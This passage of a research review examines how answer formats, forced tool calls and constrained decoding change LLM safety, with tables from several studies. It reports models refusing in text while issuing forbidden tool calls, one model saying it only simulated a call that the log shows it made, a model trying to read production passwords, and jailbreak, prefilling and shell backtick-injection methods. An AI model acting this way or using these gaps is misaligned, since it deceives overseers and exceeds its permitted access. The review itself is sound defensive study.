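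### Safety scores that change with the format

Answer formats can also change safety scores on tests that don't involve harmful requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same 220 items on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Like the other two studies, it changed the prompt and the answer set but did not mask tokens.

| What the test measures | Multiple choice | Open question |
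|---|---|---|
| Resistance to agreeing with the user's opinion (sycophancy) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

In multiple-choice form, the models scored lower on the three safety-related tests but higher on the general knowledge test, so the format probably doesn't lower performance in general. On the knowledge test, the options probably help because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. On the sycophancy test, one option is the answer the user wants to hear, and listing it may make the model more likely to choose it.

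The format can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 led on the open questions (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

These differences do not prove that the models behaved less safely, because the scoring changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the letter, while another model scored the open answers. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a measurement problem. Chen and colleagues applied the same severity measure to the open question and the required choice, so this doubt applies less to their results.

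Gringras also found that the way researchers count refusals can decide the result. Searching for typical refusal phrases instead of using a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. The refusal rates in Epifantsev and colleagues' study depend on such phrases, so they warrant caution.

### With and without a mask

None of these three studies compares the same harmful requests with a mask on and off, and few published studies do. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed but measured only accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, most safety research on masks uses them to enforce safety rules, and only a few studies examine how they can lead to unsafe content. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Zhang and colleagues' own tests, which were limited to code. A Python grammar raised harmful compliance in all three models before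 CodeShield training.

The closest comparison for a JSON schema comes from *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), which tested whether models accept unsafe restaurant orders. Li gave four open models 300 orders to convert into records that a restaurant's system could execute. The schema's status field lets the model accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it on safety grounds. Every prompt contained the schema, and half of the runs also used the provider's strict schema mode, which presumably applies a mask. An acceptance counted as unsafe if the order conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet, or included an item not on the menu.

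| Model | Valid records, prompt only | Unsafe acceptances, prompt only | Unsafe acceptances, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

Strict mode made every record valid and did not raise the rate of unsafe acceptances for any model. The rate fell significantly for Llama and Gemma, the two models that had produced invalid records without strict mode, and hardly changed for the others. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with code, and the refusal value in the schema may partly explain the difference.

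However, most of the improvement had little to do with danger to the customer. Across all four models, unsafe acceptances fell from 221 to 193. Of the 28 fewer errors, 17 involved items or extras that the restaurant does not sell, 8 involved dishes that were safe only with an ingredient removed, and 3 involved orders that conflicted outright with an allergy or diet (down from 77 to 74). Llama also chose the correct status less often in strict mode (69.7% of cases, compared with 74.3%).

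Li's study is small and uses invented orders, a single prompt and one provider. The customers were not trying to cause harm, so refusal training had little bearing on the task. The results still show that enforcing a schema need not make decisions less safe when the schema includes a way to say no.

The effect of a mask on malicious requests probably depends on what the schema permits. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of tool calls, points out that a grammar determines where the output stops as well as which tokens it may contain. If a mask limits the output to one of four letters, each a harmful choice, every output is harmful, but none can contain the explanations that made up the severe rate. A schema with a choice field and a free-text field for reasons is closer to the format in which Chen and colleagues measured the highest severe rates. The model could also refuse in the text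 field, so only a test with the mask on and off would show how often it refuses there and how often it helps.

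## Refusal in text and action in tool calls

Someone still has to act on a model's harmful answer in a multiple-choice test, but a program executes a tool call directly, often before anyone has read the text beside it. In a single turn, a model can refuse a request in text and also issue the tool call that fulfils it, and the program will run the call despite the refusal.

### Automatic and forced tool calls

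A developer sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. A hospital's tool might be called `retrieve_patient_record` and take a patient number and a true-or-false value for whether to include protected health information. The server writes the tool definitions into the prompt, as Anthropic's *Define tools* describes for Claude. The model then generates tokens as usual, and a tool call is a stretch of that output in an agreed layout. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments, which the developer's program uses to run the tool. The program adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues with more calls or a final reply.

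With automatic tool choice, the usual default, the model decides whether to call a tool. A forced tool call requires it to call one, either any tool on the list or a specific one the developer names. *Tool Calling*, from vLLM's documentation, explains that the setting also affects whether a mask applies in the vLLM server.

| Setting | What the model may produce | Does vLLM enforce the tool's schema? |
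|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Text, a call, or both | Only if the developer marks at least one tool as strict |
| Required | At least one call to any listed tool | Yes |
| Named function | A call to that function | Yes |
| None | Text only | Not applicable |

When tool choice is automatic and tools are not marked strict, the model writes freely and vLLM extracts any calls from the raw text. If the tools are marked strict, a structural tag enforces the schema on the arguments. In both cases, the model can refuse in prose instead of making a call.

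A forced call removes that choice. Anthropic's server writes the start of the call, so Claude must continue it and cannot explain anything first, even if the user asks. *ToolChoice*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, likewise specifies that a model required to use a tool generates no text. A forced call also leaves no room for the written reasoning that GPT-4o-mini needed on hard mathematics problems.

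A model that is forced to call a tool can still avoid harm by choosing a harmless tool, leaving out the protected health information, or writing a refusal in a text argument. None of these is possible if the list contains only one tool and every permitted use of it is harmful. A developer who needs forced calls can therefore add a tool that only declines, which serves the same purpose as a refusal value in a schema.

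Forced tool calls are not always available. Anthropic rejects them when Claude's thinking mode is on, and Claude Mythos Preview doesn't support them at all. Developers then have to ask the model in the prompt to use the tool, and it can refuse.

### Refusing in the reply after making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse in words but still make a forbidden tool call. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six settings, such as a drug trial, a school and a law firm. Each setting had seven scenarios in which a user tried to get restricted data, for example by posing as a senior official or inventing an emergency. The simulated tools returned made-up records with planted personal details.

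A fixed rule for each setting decided whether a call was forbidden, so the result didn't depend on a judge model. In four settings, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted. In the other two, the rule also checked the arguments. A search for typical refusal phrases classified the text, and a reply that contained any of the planted details did not count as a refusal. The main safety measure is the share of interactions without a forbidden call. To see how far text and calls diverge, Cartagena and Teixeira also counted the interactions that contained both a text refusal and a forbidden call. A supplementary figure gives these as a share of all text refusals:

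`conditional rate = (text refusals with a forbidden call) / (all text refusals)`

Cartagena and Teixeira used three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety-reinforced one added instructions to check authorization before every call and to explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging one told the model to call the relevant tools first and to call them proactively.

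| Model | Forbidden call, neutral | Forbidden call, safety-reinforced | Forbidden call, tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 interactions but made a forbidden call in 211 (79.3%) of them. This rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. Under the safety-reinforced prompt, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek, and there were still 219 cases across the six models in which a model refused in text and made a forbidden call.

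These cases do not show that the models said one thing while intending another. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, which the model writes after all its calls have ended. A model may query a database, find private data in the result and then decline to pass it on. They scored this the same as a model taking the data while claiming to refuse, and they acknowledge that in some of the 219 cases the model may have been declining to share what it had found. None of the 219 replies revealed the planted details, since any that did would not have counted as a refusal.

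Cartagena and Teixeira respond that the call itself is the violation, because a real database would have received the query whatever the model wrote afterwards. This argument is strong for a call that exports a file or changes a record. It is weaker for a lookup whose result only the model sees, though even that may break a rule about who can access medical records.

Claude's low rates also come largely from making few calls. It called no tool in 74% of interactions under the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In interactions with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call between 76% and 89% of the time. DeepSeek's unexpected improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt also came from making fewer calls of every kind.

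Claude's written reasoning before some of its failures suggests how a model can refuse a request in text and still make the forbidden call. In one run, it recognized an attempt to manipulate it and decided to follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. A separate program blocked those calls. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

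Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls may come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the one for text. Their own results are evidence against a complete separation. A few sentences about authorization cut GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls from 69% to 27%, so safety instructions written in prose clearly affect how the model uses tools.

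### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate responses to matched requests. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions: a chat without tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that added pressure or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as those requesting protected health information or omitting a required approval. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools, depending on the model.

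The table covers 384 harmful requests per model, with the ordinary tool prompt. (The last column follows from the other three.)

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
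| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

A model that refuses a request in chat is less likely to make an unsafe tool call for it, but often not by much. Qwen made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 62% of those it had not. Llama's rate was about half as high for requests it had refused as for those it had not. Command R looks safe mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

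Adding pressure or a jailbreak raised the rate for refused requests to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered the rate for all five, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Some of the logs contain a refusal and an unsafe call in the same turn. In one, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma declined and asked for a patient number. The user had not given one, but the same turn contained a call for patient 12345 with protected health information included. In another, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate the tool, and said it had only simulated the call, but the log contains a complete call.

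Gemma may have written these calls as examples, and the parser may have treated them as real. Gupta and colleagues only recorded the calls, but a live system would have run them either way. A schema mask would not prevent this, because an example call can satisfy the schema.

### Why restoring the refusal signal had little effect

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a refusal direction much as Epifantsev and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions, but from the difference between harmful and benign chat prompts. The component of a model's internal state h along this direction gives a single number,

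`a = h · r`

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. In four of the five models, this number was significantly lower when the harmful request came with tools. Llama was the exception. In all five, a lower number predicted an unsafe call fairly well. The AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, was between 0.76 and 0.86.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, they restored it. While the model processed a request with tools, they replaced its state at one layer with

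`h_new = h + (a_chat − a_tools) · r`

which gives the signal the strength it had in the matching chat prompt and leaves the rest of the state alone. This reversed 34% of the unsafe calls for Command R, 24% for Qwen, 20% for Mistral and 13% for Llama. It reversed 90% for Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

In most of the reversed cases, the model made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, between 80% and 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model uses a tool more than how safely it uses one.

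Most unsafe calls may have remained for several reasons. Llama's signal had hardly dropped, so there was little to restore. A model may also represent refusal in other directions, at other layers or at other positions in the text, and the experiment changed one number at one layer. Even in chat, the direction doesn't control refusal consistently. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The tool prompts also differed from the chat prompts in wording as well as in the availability of tools, and the wording may have had effects that this signal doesn't capture.

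### Separating the tools from the instruction to use them

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt in steps to separate these influences. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for tool-using models. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little consistent effect on refusal when no tools were provided. Adding the tools lowered refusal in every model, even when the prompt told the model to answer in prose. An explicit instruction to make the tool call lowered it further.

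| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, told to answer in prose | Refused when told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

A judge model evaluated the chat answers, while a program checked the tool conditions for calls to the relevant functions, so the chat column is not strictly comparable with the other two. The difference in method cannot explain the drop between the last two columns, which use the same check.

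Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models still represented the harmfulness of a request when tools were present. A measure derived from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. This fits the weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues found, since a weaker signal can still distinguish harmful requests but lead to fewer refusals.

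*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar drop in models that accept images, which refused less often with tools than without them on three benchmarks. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response partly restored the refusals, which suggests that the harmful intent had become less prominent among the accumulated tool results.

### Whether training on text refusals changes the calls

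*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, whose only tool fetched web pages. In each of 296 requests, the user supplied an address and asked the model to carry out a harmful task based on the page. The models called the tool for 8% to 90% of these requests, compared with 95% to 100% when the user asked only for a summary of the same page.

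For harmful requests, 33.6% of tool calls came in a turn that also contained a refusal in text. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B. GPT-4o classified the text and counted as refusals only objections to the harmfulness of the request, not statements that the model lacked an ability. The main doubt about the cases in *Mind the GAP* was that the models might have refused in reaction to the result of the call, but here they wrote the refusals before they had seen the page.

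Fetching a public page may do no harm in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged the answers that followed. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. Mistral 7B would have ranked as the safest of the seven models by calls alone, because it called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers without a call were harmful.

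They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 benign requests paired with normal answers. The training data contained no tools or tool calls, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test.

| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before and after | Calls for benign requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
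| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

In the first three models, learning to refuse in text also reduced harmful calls and left most benign ones intact. Llama 3.2 3B lost about a fifth of its benign calls, and Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool. Qwen instead produced repeated call markers. Nawal and colleagues call this a pilot because they trained each model only once, with the same settings. Gentler training might have preserved tool use in the models that lost it.

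The three successes are further evidence that refusals in text and decisions about calls are connected. They also depend on automatic tool choice, which lets a model refuse instead of making the call. If a server forced the call, the models could not output the refusals they had learned, just as under the Python grammar that Zhang and colleagues used.

### What a test of the mask would need

These studies show that a safe reply does not guarantee a safe tool call, but they provide little evidence about guided generation. They varied the prompt, the tools or the model's internal state, and did not compare the same requests with and without a mask. The models could also decline to make a call, and often did. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, Wu and colleagues got harmful answers in more than 90% of attempts by forcing earlier models to execute functions. That attack also used specially written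 function definitions, so the forced call was not the only change.

An experimenter could isolate the mask's effect by sending the same harmful requests to one model three times, with the same system prompt and tools. The first run would use automatic tool choice without strict marking, the second would add strict marking, and the third would require a tool call. vLLM suits this test because by default it puts the tool definitions in the prompt whatever the tool-choice setting. A set of legitimate requests would show whether any gain in safety came with fewer useful calls.

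The experimenter would have to count malformed calls separately. Suppose that in the first run, 100 harmful requests produce 60 refusals without a call, 30 valid forbidden calls and 10 forbidden calls that do not parse. Strict marking could raise the number of working forbidden calls from 30 to 40 by correcting their format, even if the model was no more willing to help. Requiring a call would also turn the 60 refusals into calls, so the number of forbidden calls could be anywhere from 40 to 100, depending on how often the model chose harmless tools and arguments. Repeating all three runs with a tool for declining would show how many of those calls the model would use to refuse.

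The size of the effect probably depends on how often a model still refuses when the prompt tells it to make the call. In the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 9.6% of harmful requests under such a prompt, so forcing the call could change few outcomes. gpt-oss-20b still refused 79.4%, and a forced call would remove its usual way of refusing.

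## Using constraints to exclude unsafe actions

A forced tool call can take away a model's way of refusing, but a constraint can take away a harmful action by the same means. If H is the set of harmful outputs and the grammar permits none of them, then

`q(y) = 0` for every output y in H

A token that the mask forbids has zero probability, regardless of the model's training or how persuasive the request is. An attacker may get past refusal training with a jailbreak, or plant instructions in a document that the model reads, but the model still cannot write a forbidden token. Refusal training only makes harmful answers less likely.

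Using a constraint to exclude unsafe outputs requires someone to define those outputs as a set of strings. That is easy for a command that deletes a file, because the command has a fixed form. It is much harder for bad medical advice, which can take any form and may be good advice for a different patient.

### A file tool that cannot delete

Suppose an assistant answers questions about a company's reports, which are all in one directory. The developer gives it a file tool and enforces this grammar for every call:

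```
call: "read /reports/" name ".txt"
name: /[a-z0-9_]{1,40}/
```

The second line allows names of 1 to 40 lower-case letters, digits and underscores. Every allowed call begins with "read", so the mask blocks "delete" and "write" at the start of a call.

The narrow pattern for names also matters because it excludes dots and slashes. In a file path, two dots stand for the directory above, so `/reports/../payroll.txt` begins with the right directory but leads out of it. A grammar that checked only the beginning of the path would allow this.

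| Call | Does the grammar permit it? |
|---|---|
| `read /reports/sales_2026.txt` | Yes |
| `read /reports/sales_2025.txt`, when the user asked about 2026 | Yes |
| `read /reports/../payroll.txt` | No |
| `delete /reports/sales_2026.txt` | No |

The second row is an ordinary content error, which no grammar for file names can catch. The grammar also doesn't constrain the model's reply to the user, so the model could repeat a confidential figure from a report it was allowed to read. A permitted name could be a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, possibly outside the directory. If the assistant also has a shell tool, it can use that to delete the reports.

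Blocking a call shifts its probability to the calls that remain, so a developer also has to consider what those calls can do. If a user asks the assistant to delete an old report and the server forces a tool call, the model has to read a file instead, which does no damage. If the grammar also permitted "overwrite", the model could erase the report's contents. In the web API tests by Maninger and colleagues, calls to real but wrong endpoints became more common after the mask removed the nonexistent ones. Including a call that only declines helps here too, and every other call in the grammar should be tolerable even as a response to the wrong request.

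### NVIDIA's grammars for shell commands

A shell is much harder to constrain than a file tool, because one line of text can read files, change them, open network connections and start other programs. In *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026), NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, describes an experiment with such constraints. The team wrote a program that turns a command's help text into a grammar of its options and arguments, then enforced the grammars with llguidance in llama.cpp.

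The team gave 13 small models the same 299 tasks with and without the grammars. The average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 16.7% to 59.2%.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | No grammar | Grammar and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic input and output | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Filtering and transforming data | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| Gathering information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
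| Loops, chains and other shell constructs | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

Part of the gain may come from error checking and retries rather than from the mask. In the grammar runs, a separate program checked each command's syntax before execution. If it found an error, the model received the error message and rewrote the command without a mask. In the runs without a grammar, the model could not retry this way. Across all models and tasks, the combined method fixed 676 failures. It also broke 181 tasks that the models had passed unaided, because the grammar either was incomplete or conflicted with how the model would otherwise have done the task.

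These are gains in reliability. NVIDIA measured whether the commands completed the task, not whether they caused damage. In one published example, the task was to read a list of file names and delete those files. A model with 360 million parameters was about to stop in the middle of the command, but the grammar steered it towards `xargs`, the program that would carry out the deletion. This deletion was legitimate, but the grammar would have steered the model towards completing an unwanted one in the same way.

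NVIDIA's published grammar for the search command `grep` accepts some unsafe commands, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that its grammars exclude them all. The grammar bans semicolons, pipes and parentheses in the search term, which blocks several ways of adding a second command. But it allows backticks, and Bash runs any text between backticks as a separate command. The grammar therefore accepts ``grep `reboot` notes.txt``, which would try to restart the computer before searching the file.

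The post suggests adding safety rules to the grammars, such as a ban on destructive options, a mandatory time limit for network commands, and web addresses that begin with "https". Each of these can be checked from the text of the command. A command could still satisfy the last two rules and send a password file to a stranger. The retry would also have to change, because a model that writes its second attempt without a mask can ignore the rules.

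### Secure code

Research on secure code comes closer to measuring harm by testing whether the finished program has a vulnerability. Constraints may forbid a dangerous function or require a phrase associated with a defence. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 method that needs no special training data and could beat steering through a model's parameters. It was released with CodeGuard+, a benchmark that requires code to be both secure and correct. A later system, SCodeGen, compiles the constraints into an automaton and runs almost as fast as unconstrained generation, even with several constraints at once.

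According to the survey, such methods provide a hard guarantee without retraining, but only against vulnerabilities that can be expressed in tokens. Even this claim is too strong for some of the methods it includes, which only lower the scores of unwanted tokens, so those tokens can still appear.

A required phrase also doesn't ensure that the defence works. Patir and colleagues tested various models and coding agents and found programs that appeared to follow the relevant security principle but remained open to attack, and others that blocked the attack by an unexpected method. A constraint requiring the expected defence would accept the first kind and reject the second.

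*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a related weakness. It compares constrained decoding on CodeGuard+ with steering, which changes a model's internal state to move it towards secure code. When the researchers reversed the steering while the constraints were on, the constrained method returned no code if the required phrases were missing. An empty answer has no vulnerabilities, so a security score that ignored whether the program worked would count it as secure. Steering produced working code substantially more often, and the best results came from steering alone or combined with another method. The paper also argues that phrases chosen for one set of tasks don't carry over to new ones.

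A mask can't exclude some other vulnerabilities because it works on half-written programs, whose security can depend on code not yet written. For example, a program that uses a stranger's text in a database query is insecure unless it first removes any commands hidden in the text. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that a checker can't tell whether a half-written program is insecure, because the program may still clean the text later. A mask could forbid the query until the model has written a call to a function named `sanitize`, but the model could satisfy that rule with a `sanitize` function that does nothing.

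The paper proposes using diffusion models, which draft all parts of a program together, so that a checker can evaluate the whole program. A developer can do something similar by running a security scanner on ordinary output before using it. Both methods have to approximate, because no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it ever does something unsafe.

### Rules that change with the situation

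Whether an action is safe often depends on what has happened before it. A robot shouldn't lift a box before it has closed its gripper, although lifting is harmless afterwards. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. With W for "weak until", which also covers the case where the gripper never closes, the rule is

`(not lift) W close`

A program can turn this rule into an automaton with two states. In the first, the mask blocks "lift". When the model writes "close", the automaton moves to the second state, where the mask allows both actions. This works like the automaton for yes and no answers, but tracks actions instead of letters.

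The guarantee covers only the order of commands in the plan. The gripper may still close on nothing, or a person may step under the arm after the model writes the plan. A program that updates the state from the robot's sensors can catch the first problem if it waits for a reading before permitting "lift". The second requires an emergency stop that works independently of the model.

In *From Valid Output to Bounded Actions*, Louf extends the idea to software agents. He proposes changing the constraint as the agent works. The program would remove tools that the agent may not call at that moment and limit the arguments to what the situation allows, so that the agent can't express a forbidden action. He gives no results for this proposal. Louf co-wrote the original Outlines paper and heads dottxt, which sells the technology.

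A refund assistant illustrates the proposal. Before the customer logs in, the grammar allows only a login request and a call that transfers the conversation to a person. After the login, the program looks up the customer's orders and adds a refund call that accepts only those order numbers and, for each order, an amount no greater than the price paid. A refund for someone else's order then has zero probability, even if the customer talks the model into it. A fixed schema that accepts any order number and any positive amount would allow that refund.

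This works only if the program determines the situation from a source the model can't influence. If the grammar allowed refunds whenever the model wrote "customer verified", a customer would only have to get the model to write those words. The order list also has to be correct, and the model could still refund one of the customer's own orders without good reason.

### The same check after generation

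These guarantees don't require masking. A validator that accepts exactly the same strings as the grammar, and runs before the tool does, prevents forbidden calls from taking effect just as well. The refund program could let the model write freely and then reject any order number that doesn't belong to the customer.

Permissions can go further because they apply to the action itself. If the file assistant runs under an account that may only read the reports directory, the operating system will block deletions from any tool, including the shell. It will also block access through a symbolic link to a file that the account may not read. A sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the system, limits the damage from commands that nobody thought to forbid. Both still work if the grammar has a gap, like the one for backticks, or if a library enforces only part of a schema,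 as XGrammar did in many of the tests by Geng and colleagues. NVIDIA recommends running constrained commands in a sandbox.

Enforcing constraints during generation mainly saves retries, which matters for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. But masking disallowed tokens can also lead the model to replace a blocked call with a permitted one that nobody wanted. A program that checks each call after generation and stops at the first rejection avoids this because it doesn't make a substitute call.

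Masking has a clearer safety advantage when the harm comes from the text itself. Many chat programs show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks only the complete reply acts too late. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* proposes a mask for this case. It checks a moving window of the latest text for the patterns of email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers, and blocks the tokens that would complete them. A server could also hold back the last few words until a filter has checked them, which would give similar protection with a short delay.

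A mask can also hide evidence that a model tried to do something unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira could see that Claude had tried to read production passwords because a separate program blocked the calls and the attempts were logged. If a mask had ruled out those calls, the log would have shown only permitted actions. As with the missing dose, the server could keep some of this information by recording Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens. A sharp drop in Z at the point where the model names a tool could mean that it was about to choose a forbidden one.

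### Steering a model towards refusal

Most harmful text has no fixed pattern, so some researchers judge it with a second model instead of a grammar. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observe that a jailbroken model still gives some probability to openings such as "Sorry", and they try to make those openings the most likely.

They first fine-tune a copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful requests, which gives them a more cautious expert model. At each of the first two tokens, the program considers only tokens that rank high in both models. It scores each candidate v as

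`score(v) = p(v) + α · (p_expert(v) − p(v))`

where p is the original model's probability and α is 3 in the main tests. The program then rescales the scores into probabilities. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.8 and "I" 0.1, while the expert gives "Sure" 0.1 and "I" 0.8. The score for "Sure" is −1.3 and the score for "I" is 2.2, so a program that takes the highest score begins with "I", probably the start of a refusal. On a harmless request, the two models usually agree and the scores hardly change. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

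On Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model with weak refusal training, SafeDecoding lowered the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak from 40–100% to 0–9%. The model's score on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, and generation took 7% longer.

These results measure harm more directly than NVIDIA's do, but the method does not guarantee safe responses. In 31 of 250 responses, the model began by refusing and then complied. The main attack success rate may miss such cases because it counts any response containing a typical refusal phrase as a failed attack, and SafeDecoding is designed to produce these phrases. But a separate rating by GPT-4 supports the overall result. For the jailbreak that uses an optimized string of characters, which had always succeeded before, the average harm rating fell from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5.

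*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) addresses the weakness after the opening of a response. Its expert is a separate model with only 1.1 billion parameters, trained to stop even after it has begun a harmful answer. The small model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, an existing technique for faster generation. The program tracks the share of proposals that the large model accepts. When the share is high, the request is probably harmless, and the program gives the large model more weight. When the share drops, the program gives the small model more weight and also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

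They tested both methods against prefilling, an attack that writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model. The table gives the attack's success rate with 20 prefilled tokens.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference, probably because it acts only on the first two tokens and the attack had already fixed how the answer begins. The newer method greatly reduced the attack's success rate and made generation 8% to 29% faster. But the small expert is weak at mathematics, and Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

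Neither method would restore a refusal that a schema forbids, because a mask applied last overrides the expert. The expert could still make a refusal value inside the record more likely if it had been trained on such answers, but neither paper tested this.

Researchers use the same technique for secure code, with a small model trained on security as the expert. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoGATE* that the expert can mislead the larger model when the code is unlike anything in the expert's training data. Their method reduces the expert's influence when its predictions are uncertain, and produced code that was both working and secure up to 12.6% more often than an earlier method of this kind. An expert can handle cases that no rule covers, but it can also be wrong about them, while a grammar always gives the same result for the same string.

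### Banned words

Word filters were an early attempt to control meaning with rules about strings. In 1996, the internet provider AOL blocked people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its filter matched an obscene word within the town's name and could not take meaning into account.

A list of banned words can block harmless text and still allow harmful text. A ban on "bomb" prevents a model from explaining how to make a bath bomb or summarizing a history of the Second World War. It doesn't prevent instructions for an "explosive device", since the model may switch to a synonym and change nothing else. A ban on single tokens is weaker still, because the model can spell the word with smaller tokens. A library that tracks the whole string prevents that workaround, but it still blocks harmless uses of the word and misses synonyms.

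Patterns for private data work better because a credit card number is a harmful string regardless of the surrounding text. But a mask for email addresses would also block a company's own support address, and it would miss an address written out in words.

Researchers who test safety also rely on word lists. Wang and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B with SafeDecoding on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and counted how often it wrongly refused. The rate was 65.6% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 28.4% when measured by a judge model, probably because many replies contained an apology or a warning and then answered the question. The search greatly overstated how often SafeDecoding refused, and a similar search could overstate its safety in the jailbreak tests.

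### Who writes the constraint

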